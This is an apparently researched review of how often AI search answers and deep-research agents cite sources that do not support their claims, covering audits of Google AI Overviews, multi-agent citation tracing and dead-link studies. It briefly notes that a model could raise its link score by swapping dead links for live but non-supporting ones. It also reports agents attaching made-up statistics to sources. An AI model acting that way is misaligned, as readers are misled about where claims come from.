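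The CiteVQA judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also one of the 20 models tested, and it had the highest strict score among the open models. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists among the known faults of model judges that they prefer their own output. The comparison with experts covered only responses from GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so it can't rule out that Qwen3-VL-235B scored its own responses too generously.

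### Misattributions that detectors miss

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) combined six existing datasets in which people had marked unsupported words and phrases in model output. They asked GPT-5-mini to find these passages by comparing each response with its source. It found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 marked passages and missed the other 2,524.

Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the missed passages by type. It classed 7% as misattribution, meaning plausible content assigned to the wrong source, person or context, and 64% as mistakes by the people who had marked the passages. Misattribution therefore makes up about a fifth of the real misses. These shares are approximate because nobody checked GPT-5.4's sorting by hand. They also don't show how often detectors miss misattributions, because Huang and Lane did not sort the passages that GPT-5-mini found.

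Misattributions are probably hard to catch because every part of the statement can appear in the source. Suppose a document has one paragraph on George Harrison's first solo album and another on Paul McCartney's, and the model gives the release date of Harrison's album as the date for McCartney's. A judge that looks for matching words will find the date, the name and the album in the document, but to notice the error it has to check which album the date belongs to. An invented date would be easier to spot because it would appear nowhere in the document.

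### Missing pages, fragments and the judge's own knowledge

A judge can't assess a page that the software failed to fetch. In the medical audit, this affected 11.7% of the pages cited by AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues set aside 2,618 statements as indeterminate for this reason. Leaving them out slightly favors Google, since a statement with an unreadable page can still count as supported but never as unsupported. HallOumi's uncorrected rate would have been 39% if all 2,618 had been unsupported and 56% if all had been supported.

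Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, so claims that relied on those pages could fail. If such pages did support every failed claim they might have supported, the share of unsupported claims would drop from 11.0% to 5.3%. Some pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather forecasts, only 48% of claims passed, probably because the pages had newer forecasts by then.

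An automatic link check won't reliably find missing pages. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* counts a link as accessible if the server returns the code for a successful request. Some sites return the same code with a login form or an error message, and the judge then reads the form or message instead of the article.

A judge can also make mistakes when it sees only a short extract of the source. Some of Google's links include a text fragment, which makes the browser jump to a particular passage. Xu and colleagues gave their verifier the full pages along with these fragments. In one of their examples, an overview said that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., but one cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. A judge that saw only the words about the ending time could easily have accepted the page as direct support.

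Finally, a judge may accept a source that doesn't support a claim because the claim matches what the judge learned in training. For example, it might approve a link to the page on the "White Album" for the claim that *Wonderwall Music* was Harrison's first solo album. This error is especially harmful when measuring misattribution because it affects accurate answers most. The judge may reliably reject bad sources for false answers but accept them for true ones, so the evaluator should measure specificity on accurate answers alone.

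A simple test is to give the judge true, well-known claims paired with unrelated pages. If it accepts a claim, that suggests it is relying on its own knowledge or not reading carefully. A harder test is to edit a relevant page so that it contradicts the claim. If the page now names a different album as Harrison's first, the judge should reject the claim that it was *Wonderwall Music*, even though the claim is true.

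## How often search answers are right but poorly sourced

Two audits from 2026 checked both whether Google's AI Overviews were correct and whether their sources supported them. Oumi used short factual questions, and Agnoli and colleagues used health questions. Two other large studies, one of AI Overviews and one of language models answering medical questions, measured only whether the sources supported the answers. The published shares of unsupported material range from about 11% to more than half, largely because the researchers counted different things.

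### Oumi's audit for The New York Times

The Times asked Oumi for an analysis after coming across its HallOumi classifier. Oumi's software typed the SimpleQA questions into Google and took a screenshot of each overview. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It then collected the passages the overview linked to.

Oumi used GPT-5 to compare each overview with the reference answer, and HallOumi++, a newer version it had not released, to judge whether the cited passages supported each claim. It ran both checks in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews for the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

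| | October, Gemini 2 | February, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews not fully supported | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, of all overviews | about 54% | 39% |

The first two rows come from the Times story, which the Miami Herald ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The 39% comes from Oumi's post of 14 April 2026, by Stefan Webb. The 54% is the 85% accuracy multiplied by 63%, the share of correct overviews that had full support in October.

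The February figures are consistent with each other. If 91% of overviews were correct and 39% were both correct and fully supported, then 43% of the correct ones (39/91) had full support and 57% did not. The published figure is 56%. The difference could come from rounding or from the choice of questions, because Oumi compared the two Gemini versions only on questions for which it had usable overviews from both.

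Between October and February, accuracy rose by six points, but the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell by about 15 points, a decline that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

The 56% can include overviews whose links support the answer but not some other claim, so it is not the rate at which Google credited the answer itself to the wrong source. GPT-5 judged only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ judged every claim in the overview. Suppose an overview correctly names *Wonderwall Music* as George Harrison's first solo album, links to a biography that supports this, and then adds a remark about the recording sessions that the biography doesn't contain. Oumi would count this overview as correct but not fully supported.

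Longer overviews are more likely to fail such a test. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being supported, an overview with ten claims would have a 60% chance of passing. The increase from 37% to 56% could therefore partly reflect longer overviews, but Oumi's post doesn't give their length in either round. Webb suggests the increase may also have occurred because models that reason at length before answering make more unsupported claims.

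The misattribution rate for the answers themselves could be anywhere from zero to 56%. Oumi also reports that the cited passages supported 67% of all claims. If the claims containing the correct answers were supported at the same rate, about a third of those answers would have had a wrong source. The true share may be lower, because the links Google picks for a question are more likely to cover its answer than the details around it. HallOumi++ checked each claim separately, so Oumi could find the actual rate by using only the results for claims that answer the questions.

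Oumi also gave HallOumi++ less text than a user would have. Many of Google's links jump to a particular passage, and Oumi counted only that passage as the source. A claim failed if the supporting sentence was two paragraphs further down, even though a user could confirm it by reading the whole page. So the 56% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of how often users couldn't confirm the overviews.

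Most of the examples in the Times story are false answers, so they aren't misattributions. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Google linked to a Facebook page without a date, a travel blog that was vague about the year, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but wrote that there was no record of his induction.

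### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

A Google spokesperson told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google later also objected to Oumi's use of one AI system to grade another, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*.

Errors in SimpleQA affect the accuracy figures but hardly change the support figures, because judging support doesn't require a reference answer. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on the cleaned-up version that Google prefers.

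Oumi answered the objection about AI judges by saying that it had checked a sample by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positive judgments and had a false negative rate of about 3%. With a sample this small, a judge that got one overview in ten wrong would still have a 7% chance of making no mistakes. In the medical audit, a compressed version of the public HallOumi rejected about a quarter of the statements that people judged supported. If HallOumi++ were as strict, many of the overviews in the 56% would have full support.

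A strict classifier is less of a problem when comparing October with February, because the same one judged both rounds. It could still distort the comparison if Gemini 3 paraphrases its sources more and the classifier has trouble with paraphrase.

Google's objection to the questions is harder to answer. SimpleQA's writers looked for questions that would trip up a language model, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that this raises the failure rate. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid". But he said that outside evaluations are crucial, and that researchers have to test through the ordinary search page because Google offers them no more controlled way to query these products.

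Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Oumi sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and its post about the audit invites readers to try it. The post's headline is that 50% of AI Overviews are "untrustworthy", which includes any overview with even one unsupported claim. Google prefers to be judged on accuracy. In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee on 28 April, three weeks after the Times story, Google (2026) offered the factual accuracy of its AI search features as "an objective indicator" of how it deals with misinformation. The letter gives Gemini 3 Pro's score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, but not how often the links in AI Overviews support the text. SimpleQA Verified tests what a model can answer without searching, so the score doesn't measure the quality of the links.

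Google has released newer models since the audit, beginning with Gemini 3.5 in May, so 56% may no longer be right.

### The medical audit

Agnoli and colleagues collected their overviews more recently, from 16 to 18 September 2026. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and received overviews for 96.4% of them. After correcting for HallOumi's errors, they estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements were supported by a page cited for them.

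That percentage leaves out statements without a citation. The overviews contained 4,996 factual statements with no source, a fifth of all their text units. If these and the 2,618 statements set aside because of unreadable pages are included, about 35% of the factual statements had a citation known to support them. The share would be 48% if every statement set aside was also supported.

Physicians had written lists for HealthBench of what a good answer to each question should include and avoid, and the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against these lists. On average, the overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

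Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview was supported and how high it scored, though they had expected better-supported overviews to score higher. Their measure, Spearman's rho, is 1 if a higher share of supported statements always goes with a higher score and 0 if the two are unrelated. It was 0.01 for accuracy and completeness together (95% interval −0.02 to 0.05), and 0.06 for 1,714 shorter questions, which were closer to what people usually type into Google. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

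Classifier errors would make any real correlation look weaker, but they are unlikely to have hidden a strong one. Even if they had halved the correlation, the upper end of the interval would correspond to a true value of only 0.10.

A more serious complication is that about 89% of the accuracy points overviews lost on the lists were for leaving something out, not for stating something wrong. A short overview can therefore score badly even if everything in it is true and well supported. So supported statements could still be more likely to be true than unsupported ones, despite the near-zero correlation.

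The comparison with uncited overviews has a similar weakness, because the two groups answered different questions. Google cited no sources in 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Overviews for high-risk questions also scored higher on average, mainly because many of these questions described emergencies, where an overview earns points for telling the person to seek care. This favors the uncited group, but uncited overviews were also more common for complex questions, which tended to have lower scores. A fairer comparison would use the same questions, answered with and without sources.

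Agnoli and colleagues give three possible explanations for their result, and more than one could be true:

- *The pages may be poor guides.* If web pages are out of date or depart from medical consensus, an overview can follow them faithfully and still give a bad answer.
- *Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training.* The pages it retrieves would then add little to its accuracy. However, Gemini may have learned from those same pages during training.
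- *The citations may not reflect what Gemini used.* It may write the answer first and then look for pages that match.

The audit can't show whether the overviews' advice came from the retrieved pages or whether Gemini produced it without them and the links were added afterward. The researchers write that telling these apart would require comparing the overviews with Gemini's advice without retrieval. Equal accuracy would be evidence against the idea that retrieval improves the answers, but it wouldn't show how Google chose the links. Google, quoted by Schwartz, says it adds links after the response is written. That fits the second explanation, but the links could still lead to the same pages that informed the response.

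The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Better source pages would make Gemini's answers more accurate if it follows its sources closely, but would do little if it mostly doesn't use them.

The audit measured accuracy and support on the same overviews, but it doesn't provide a misattribution rate because it judged support for each statement and accuracy for the overview as a whole. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction. To count this as a misattribution, someone would also have to establish that the advice was correct.

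If 90% of the cited statements were true, and their sources supported 56.7%, then roughly 33% to 43% of all cited statements would be true but have a bad source. That is a misattribution rate of 37% to 48% among the true statements. The 90% is only an assumption. Graders checked 861 overviews for factual errors in general, and 93.4% passed. But of 2,065 overviews for which physicians had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% contained at least one of them.

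### An audit of 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues used searches trending on Google in the United States to avoid artificial questions. They ran 55,393 of these searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 produced an AI Overview. Their software compared 98,020 claims from these overviews with the pages cited in the same overview.

It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, 2.7% contradicted a page, and the pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

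A much larger share of overviews had at least one such claim. Only 41.9% were fully supported, so 58.1% failed by Oumi's standard. This is close to Oumi's 56%, even though Xu and colleagues used a different judge and real searches, which weakens Google's objection that Oumi's result came from unusual questions. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Oumi's covers only correct overviews and Xu and colleagues included all of them.

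The failures were mild on average. The 4,350 overviews that were not fully supported contained 10,816 unsupported claims, or about 2.5 each, and a typical overview had around 13 claims. Oumi's failed overviews had a larger share of unsupported claims. At most 61% of its overviews failed, but a third of all claims lacked support, so if the overviews were of similar length, more than half of the claims in a failed overview were unsupported on average.

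Xu and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. A claim that contradicts a cited page may still be true, because the page may be wrong. In one of their examples, an overview called *Good Grief* Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director, but one cited page dated the film to 2023 and another to 2024. The 11.0% therefore includes an unknown mixture of misattributions and false claims.

It also misses some misattributions, because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link next to the claim led to a different page. For example, an overview might link a claim about *Wonderwall Music* to a page on the "White Album" and cite a Harrison biography for a later sentence. The claim would still pass if the biography supported it. Overviews had a mean of 8.1 references, so several other pages could often support a claim with the wrong link.

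### SourceCheckup, an earlier measurement

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had found similar problems before the audits of AI Overviews. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 800 common medical questions. They used their system, SourceCheckup, to assess 58,000 statement-source pairs, and doctors independently checked its assessments.

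The system generates questions like those people ask on medical forums, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study. It then collects each model's response and sources, splits the response into statements and checks each statement against those sources. In that version, four of the five models often gave web addresses that did not work. The exception was the model that searched the web before answering.

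A source can have a working link and still not support the statement it is cited for. In the 2025 study, the sources cited by GPT-4o with web search did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. Across all seven models, the share of responses that were not fully supported ranged from 50% to 90%.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, uses SourceCheckup to separate three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. SourceCheckup tests the second. It doesn't show how many of the unsupported statements were true, so, like the study by Xu and colleagues, it measures support rather than misattribution.

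### Why the unsupported share varies so much

| Study | Claims or statements without support | Answers with at least one | Was correctness measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 11.0% | 58.1% | No |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with search | about 30% | nearly half | No |
| Oumi, Gemini 3 | 33% | 56% of correct overviews | Yes, for the question asked |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 43.3% after correction | Not reported | Yes, for the whole overview |

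Most of the apparent disagreement between the studies disappears when they use the same unit. Three studies report results for whole answers, and in each, about half of the answers fail. Xu and colleagues' result for the same set of overviews changes from 11.0% to 58.1% with the choice of unit alone. The lower figure is more useful to someone checking a single sentence, and the higher figure to someone relying on the whole text.

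Of these figures, only Oumi's 56% puts a direct upper limit on the misattribution rate, because it is a share of correct answers. The percentages for single claims and statements cover both true and false content.

The share of unsupported claims still varies from 11% to 43%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest this is partly because their questions were harder than those of Xu and colleagues. In their own data, though, difficulty had only a small effect. Before correction, HallOumi accepted 52.2% of statements for the least complex questions and 46.3% for the most complex. It accepted 49.9% for the shorter questions, compared with 47.1% overall. But even the easiest HealthBench questions may be harder than a typical trending search, so difficulty could matter more than these differences suggest.

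The topic doesn't explain the gap either. Xu and colleagues found that health had the best support of any category, with 94.8% of claims supported, although it included only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues found that 56.7% of health statements were supported.

The rules about which text can support a claim probably matter more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from pages attached to that particular statement. Oumi was even narrower in one respect, using only the passages that the links pointed to. None of the studies tried two of these rules on the same overviews, so nobody knows how much each rule changes the score. Agnoli and colleagues' rule is the best of the three for measuring misattribution, because it checks each statement against the source the reader is given for it.

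The judges also differed in strictness. Correcting for HallOumi's errors lowered the unsupported share in the medical audit from 52.9% to 43.3%. The judge in the study by Xu and colleagues was too lenient in its few known mistakes, so more accurate judges would probably bring the two results closer together.

Finally, the two groups differed in how they handled pages they could not read. In the study by Xu and colleagues, a claim could fail because its support was on a social media or video page that the software had not collected. These failures might account for up to about half of the 11.0%. Agnoli and colleagues excluded statements whose sources they could not read.

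Oumi analyzed an overview only if every link pointed to a specific passage and the software could find that passage on the page. This excluded any overview that cited a PDF or linked to a page as a whole. The excluded overviews may be worse sourced, since a link to an exact passage suggests that Google had found matching text. Oumi's post doesn't give the number it excluded. The Times story mentions 5,380 cited sources for 4,326 searches, or about 1.2 per search, far below the average of 8.1 per overview that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi may have analyzed far fewer than 4,326 overviews, unless the 5,380 figure counts each page only once, however often Google cited it.

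## Finding where research agents lose the right citation

A research agent, or deep research system, searches the web many times for one question and writes a long report with citations. Most open-source versions consist of several language models that pass text to one another. Hirsch and colleagues describe three main roles:

- A *searcher* condenses the pages that a search engine returns, or copies extracts from them.
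- A *researcher* combines this material into notes with citations.
- An *orchestrator* turns the notes into the final report.

Commercial systems can have a similar structure. Anthropic's Claude Research has a lead agent, search agents and a separate citation agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

A correct statement can lose its source whenever one agent passes it to another. Suppose a research agent notes that George Harrison's *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968, citing a biography, and that the Beatles' "White Album" came out the same month, citing a page about that album. The orchestrator merges the two into one sentence and keeps only the link to the "White Album" page. The sentence is true, but the link doesn't support the part about Harrison. Checking the finished report would reveal this problem,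 but not which agent dropped the citation to the biography.

### Testing each agent against its own input

To find that agent, Hirsch and colleagues compare what each agent wrote with the text it had received, instead of with the original web pages. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, skips sentences that need no citation and takes the others through these steps:

1. Copy out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
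2. Identify which sources the input cites for each passage.
3. Set aside the passages without a source. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
4. Identify which sources the sentence itself cites. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
5. Keep only the passages whose sources all appear among the sentence's citations. If these don't support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*.

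The merged sentence about Harrison would fail at step 5. An insufficient citation is misattribution in the strict sense if the statement is true. In one real case, a researcher wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from other documents the researcher had read but not cited.

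Output that uses a source without citing it counts as missing credit. For example, one orchestrator paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but dropped the link that the researcher's note had included.

The label "uncited input reliance" covers both sentences with no link, where credit is missing, and sentences that link to a page that doesn't support them, where the credit is wrong. The judge stops at the first error, so the label doesn't show which happened.

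A "hallucination" in this scheme is a statement that the agent's input doesn't fully support, and it may still be true. In a sentence about Japanese consumers, one orchestrator added details that were not in its input, but the study it cited discussed some of them. The model had probably learned about the subject in training. A true hallucination is a misattribution when the linked page doesn't support it, but Hirsch and colleagues did not check which hallucinations were true.

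### Tracing an error back to its origin

An agent can pass this test and still repeat another agent's mistake. Hirsch and colleagues therefore start with the sentences in the final report that lack a supporting citation and test the orchestrator on each. If the orchestrator made no error, they test the agent that wrote the passage it relied on. They keep tracing back in this way until they find an error or reach a web page.

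One report cited an OECD survey for the claim that public pension reserve funds hold about 9% of their portfolios in infrastructure, but the survey doesn't support that figure. A researcher had taken the figure from other documents and cited only the survey in its note. The orchestrator then copied both the figure and the link correctly. Comparing the report with the notes would not have exposed the misattribution, because both contained the same wrong citation.

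A statement can also be faithful to its input and still be untrue. In another case, a searcher wrote in its summary that a new US Space Force office would put tracking data into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages included this claim. The researcher and the orchestrator repeated it faithfully, and it reached the reader with links to real articles about the office.

### Results for three open systems

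Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks. A sentence fails citation recall here if its citation is either wrong or missing.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
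| Final-report errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Citation errors, as a share of the orchestrator's errors | about 70% | 99% | 4% |

Wrong sources explain only part of AI-Q's 41.3% shortfall in recall. Uncited output made up 48% of its orchestrator's errors, and insufficient citations and uncited input reliance together made up about 22%. Even if all of the researcher's citation errors were wrong credit, they would account for at most 28% of the errors in AI-Q's reports. That is roughly 12% of the sentences that needed a citation, if errors were spread evenly among the failed sentences. Hallucinated statements that happened to be true would add to this.

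Some of MS-Agent's failures occurred because the orchestrator left internal codes in the final report. The agents use codes such as "Note: 02e74b" to cite their internal notes. The notes list the web pages they came from, but readers can't open the notes, so Hirsch and colleagues treated the codes as missing citations. Software could probably fix many of these failures by replacing each code with the note's links.

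TrajectoryKit mostly invented content. Its orchestrator often attached a precise, made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit ran a small model at every stage, and Hirsch and colleagues think the model's capability matters more than the number of handovers. AI-Q fits this explanation. Hallucinations were 31% of the sampled mistakes by its orchestrator and 79% of those by its researcher, which ran a much smaller model. But this evidence is observational, because nobody ran the same system with different models, and AI-Q's two agents also had different jobs.

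Agents may also make more mistakes when they have to combine more documents. Searchers that handled one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled items. AI-Q's search summaries, which cover all the pages returned for a query, had mistakes in 62% of sentences.

The orchestrator accounts for a large share of the errors partly because the tracing method starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher cites the wrong page and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method records only the orchestrator's error. Fixing the orchestrator alone would therefore probably remove fewer errors than the method attributes to it.

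Graduate students checked the method on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two annotators labeled each sentence, with a kappa of 0.71 before a third person settled disagreements. The method matched the final human labels on 76% of the sentences (kappa 0.62) and agreed with people on the supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. This agreement is good enough to trust the contrast between citation error rates of 4% and 70%, but not small differences between agents. The main results come from only 20 tasks, all in English, and exclude figures in the reports' tables.

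### Repairing the citations

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. One replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages those notes cited. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction, while report quality hardly changed. The 64.5% baseline differs from the earlier 58.7% because this test used more tasks.

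These gains are uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. All three versions answered the same questions, so comparing them task by task might give a firmer result.

The instruction may also have replaced some missing citations with wrong ones. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but all citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%. The other citation errors, insufficient citations and uncited input reliance, therefore rose from about 22% to 47% of the total. The total number of errors probably fell, but not by enough to explain this rise. But citation precision improved from 87.6% to 91.0%, which suggests that the citations AI-Q gave were no worse overall.

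Another approach is to repair citations after the agent writes the report. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, a judge checks each sentence against its cited passage. If the passage fails, software looks for a better one among the other passages the agent received. The judge checks the new passage before the software moves the citation, and the sentence stays the same. In a test where people had marked the right passage, a simple keyword search ranked it first 69% of the time. In real output, however, most of the truly unsupported claims had no supporting passage anywhere in the material.

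Developers could also keep the source in a separate record that is passed along with each claim. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five agents, each claim with a record of its source, evidence and history. When all five agents used the same model, 84% to 94% of outputs at each stage kept the record they had received intact. If losses at each stage were independent, only about 60% of claims would pass through all five stages with their records intact. The models were small, and because the claims lacked adequate evidence from the start, the experiment tested whether agents copy a record correctly, not whether they cite the right source. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes following a claim through paraphrases and summaries as an open problem.

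### Working links to relevant pages

The tracing method requires a log of everything the agents received. An evaluator with only the finished report can still test its links, as *Cited but Not Verified* does for 14 models on 130 research questions. It scores each pair of a claim and a cited page on whether the link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether the page supports the claim. The paper calls the support score "Fact Check", although it doesn't measure whether the claim is true.

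| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 tied for first place on working links and came second on relevance, but it was tenth on support. It scored 93.7% on relevance and 47.7% on support, so at least 46% of its citations led to a relevant page that didn't support the claim. A reader who clicked on a few links and glanced at the headlines would probably think the report was well sourced.

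The support scores may be too low. If a paragraph has one link at the end, the software also assigns that link to the uncited sentences before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. The software also judges each link separately, even when a claim needs two pages to support it. The scores also depend on the judge. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness*, five judges rated between about 3% and 18% of the same output as unsupported.

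Support scores fell when the researchers let the models make more tool calls, such as searches. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, GPT-5.4's score fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92%. The paper attributes the decline to information overload, which fits the poor results of AI-Q's multi-page summaries. But GPT-5.4's decline was uneven, with scores of 45.9% at 10 calls and 37.2% at 100. This test covered only two models and reported no margins of error, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

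### Links that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited pages exist. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of the page, and as stale if it had one. Across ten systems from 2024 and 2025, 5% to 18% of links didn't work, and 3% to 13% were classed as invented. The invented share may be too high because the archive doesn't save every real page.

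Two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. The result therefore doesn't show that research agents are worse in general.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links while they wrote, and the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool couldn't determine the status of another 10% to 20% of links, though most of those in a sample were live or blocked only to software. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

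The tool doesn't check page content, so a model can improve its link score by replacing a dead link with a live one to a page that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. The statement would still be misattributed.

Biomedical agents already show this pattern. In *OpenBioRQ*, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real paper. Of the citations that led to a real paper, 15.9% led to one that didn't support the claim, or 10.6% according to a different judge. One agent reported that the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, which was roughly correct, and named the right trial. But the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines.

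### Rankings that leave out citations

Developers often compare research agents by DeepResearch Bench's quality score, which covers comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability, none of which requires a correct citation. TrajectoryKit, with a citation recall of only 7.1%, scored about as well on quality as MS-Agent.

DeepResearch Bench also has a citation test, called FACT. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes its two measures, the percentage of citations that support their statements and the average number of supported citations per task. Rao and colleagues put the published percentages at 78% to 94%. These can be much higher than citation recall because they ignore statements without a citation. A report with ten factual statements and only one citation would score 100% if that citation supported its statement.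 The second measure favors longer reports because they tend to have more supported citations.

Developers can also skip the citation test. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), on an agent from the Chinese company Meituan, gives results for quality but not for FACT.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, does rate evidence. It scored ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 at 86.1 out of 100, Claude Research with Opus 5 at 69.6, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash at 46.1. The score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims. When the automatic judge flags a claim for verification, software checks the cited links and then searches for other evidence if necessary. The published score therefore doesn't show how many accurate claims had the wrong link.

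The judge also agreed with people least often on evidence, doing so for 59% of 80 pairs of reports. For overall quality, it matched human preferences on 69 of the 80 pairs, whether or not the researchers gave it the results of the source checks.

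## Credit to publishers, speakers and authors by name

A research agent usually cites its source with a link, which an evaluator can open. When an answer names a publisher, speaker or author instead, the evaluator has to find out whether they made the statement.

### Asking where an excerpt came from

One way to test only whether a model credits the right source is to give it a passage and ask where it came from. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University did this with eight AI search tools in February 2025. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave all 200 excerpts to every tool and asked for the original article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts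 for which Google listed the original article among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

They then checked by hand whether each answer had the right article, publisher and web address. They labeled an answer "partially incorrect" if some details were right and some wrong, and "completely incorrect" if none were right. Incomplete answers and refusals had their own labels. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly.

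| Tool | Result for 200 excerpts |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37% of answers wrong |
| DeepSeek Search | Wrong source for 115 excerpts (58%) |
| ChatGPT Search | Wrong article for 134 excerpts (67%) |
| Grok 3 | 94% of answers wrong |
| Gemini | One completely correct answer |
| Copilot | More refusals than answers |

The remaining tools were Perplexity Pro and Grok 2. The more expensive versions, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more excerpts correctly than Perplexity and Grok 2, but also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often. ChatGPT never declined and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

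Not all of these errors involve the wrong name. Grok 3 answered about 188 queries incorrectly, and 154 of its links led to error pages. Many of the answers with dead links may have named the right article and publisher, so the share of excerpts that Grok 3 credited to the wrong publisher could be far below 94%. Separate error rates for the article, the publisher and the link would have shown the actual share.

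Some tools credited copies instead of originals. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies on other sites for three of the ten Texas Tribune excerpts, even though Perplexity has a partnership with the Tribune. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from USA Today, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the software that collects web pages. These links would pass a test of support because the copies contain the excerpt.

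Licensing deals didn't guarantee correct credit either. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, has an agreement with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from the newspaper, and it gave no link for that one.

Because the researchers supplied the excerpt, a tool could not get the content wrong. But the source was also the whole answer, so any accuracy test that asked the same question would have caught these errors. In everyday use, an assistant credits pages it has just retrieved, which should be easier than tracing an excerpt. The Tow Center's results show that these tools were bad at tracing text in early 2025, but they don't show how often the tools misattributed statements in ordinary answers.

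An earlier test with the same design, which Columbia Journalism Review published in November 2024, covered only ChatGPT. The Tow Center does not seem to have repeated the test with newer models.

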